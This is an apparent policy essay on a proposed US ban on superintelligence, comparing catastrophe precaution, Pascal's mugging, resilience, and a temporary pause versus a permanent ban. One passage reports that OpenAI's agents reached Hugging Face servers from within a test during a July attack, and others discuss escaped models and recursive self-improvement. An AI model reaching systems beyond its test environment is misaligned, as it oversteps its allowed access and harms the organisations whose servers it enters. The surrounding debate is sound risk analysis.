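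Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. If the worst outcome of an activity is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a reliable probability, a government may reasonably act to rule out that outcome. It must still consider what losses the precaution would cause and whether it would create catastrophic dangers of its own. The principle seems to suit superintelligence well, since the possible loss is extreme and the probabilities are largely guesswork.

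But an American ban might not rule out extinction, because a foreign laboratory might still be able to build a system that kills everyone. Comparing worst cases would then give no reason to choose either policy, and the decision would again depend on probabilities. If American and foreign developers each contributed half of a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the ban would raise the chance of surviving a century from about 37% to 61%. It would not reduce the risk at all if foreign developers responded by taking more chances and their risk doubled.

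Roll Call reports that President Trump has described AI as a race, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That would be a good reason against a ban if the winner could control the system, but if nobody could, the country that built it first would lose along with everyone else. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements to deal with foreign developers, but the American ban wouldn't depend on those agreements.

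Another objection is that enormous losses can dominate every decision, however unlikely they are. If 130 trillion future lives are at stake, a policy that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 130 lives on average, so it would seem better than a policy that was certain to save 100 people from a fire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with an unarmed mugger who promises Pascal an astronomical reward in exchange for his wallet. However little Pascal believes the promise, the mugger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile.

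This is a serious problem for any argument that multiplies tiny probabilities by vast numbers, especially the one about future generations. It is less of a problem for the case against superintelligence if the risk really is near 3% or 10% a century, since people buy fire insurance against smaller chances. These percentages are only opinions, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to insist that the risk is tiny.

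### Resilience instead of a ban

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden, decisive superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads in a similar way, society will have time to find problems and adapt.

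They therefore recommend resilience, making society better able to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Stronger computer security, for instance, protects against criminals as well as escaped models. It would still be useful if forecasts of superintelligence proved wrong, whereas a ban would have caused large losses for no benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting advanced AI to a few approved organisations is hard to enforce and concentrates power. The bill's charters could concentrate power because they would require lawyers and tests that large companies can afford but small ones often can't. One department's rules would also apply to every chartered company, so an error in them could make many models fail for the same reason. However, a ban would also limit the concentration of power in one way, by preventing any single company or government from owning a system more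 capable than everybody else's.

Recent events only partly fit the resilience argument. Hugging Face survived the July attack, and the investigation led to better defences. But the attack did not depend on any organisation adopting the technology, because OpenAI's agents reached the servers from within a test. AI companies are also automating their own research far faster than factories adopted electricity, and they don't need to persuade hospitals or schools to change. The slow spread of AI products therefore offers much less protection against a model that becomes dangerous inside a laboratory.

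Resilience is also a limited response to the worst outcomes, because it works only when enough of society remains intact to absorb the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers will always have time to react, which would make a ban unnecessary. But if they are wrong, resilience will fail in the cases the bill is meant to prevent.

### A pause or a permanent ban

Some people who take the danger seriously still oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until there are better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it behave as intended. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for pushing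 Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach".

A rough calculation supports the distinction between a pause and a permanent ban. Suppose superintelligence would save a million lives a year through medical advances that nothing else could provide. A three-year pause would then mean three million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. A century-long ban would mean 100 million more deaths and would have to lower the chance by about 1.25 points. The ban could still be justified at the higher estimates of the risk, but it would have to work for the whole century. The pause would have to produce better safeguards than companies would develop without it.

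A pause is also easier to reverse, because Congress can restart development, while it may be impossible to shut down a superintelligence. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND recommends keeping as many options open as possible. Its proposals include monitoring the computing power behind advanced AI, building technology to verify international agreements, and preparing emergency plans. These measures would make a later ban easier to enforce if evidence justified one. The best reason to pause first is that they would not help if an intelligence explosion began before the plans were ready.

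Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, he told an interviewer in November that this "skinny bill" should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. It would target the process most likely to leave regulators no time to learn. The original bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so the new bill would have to specify how much AI research a model may do before a human must approve the next step.
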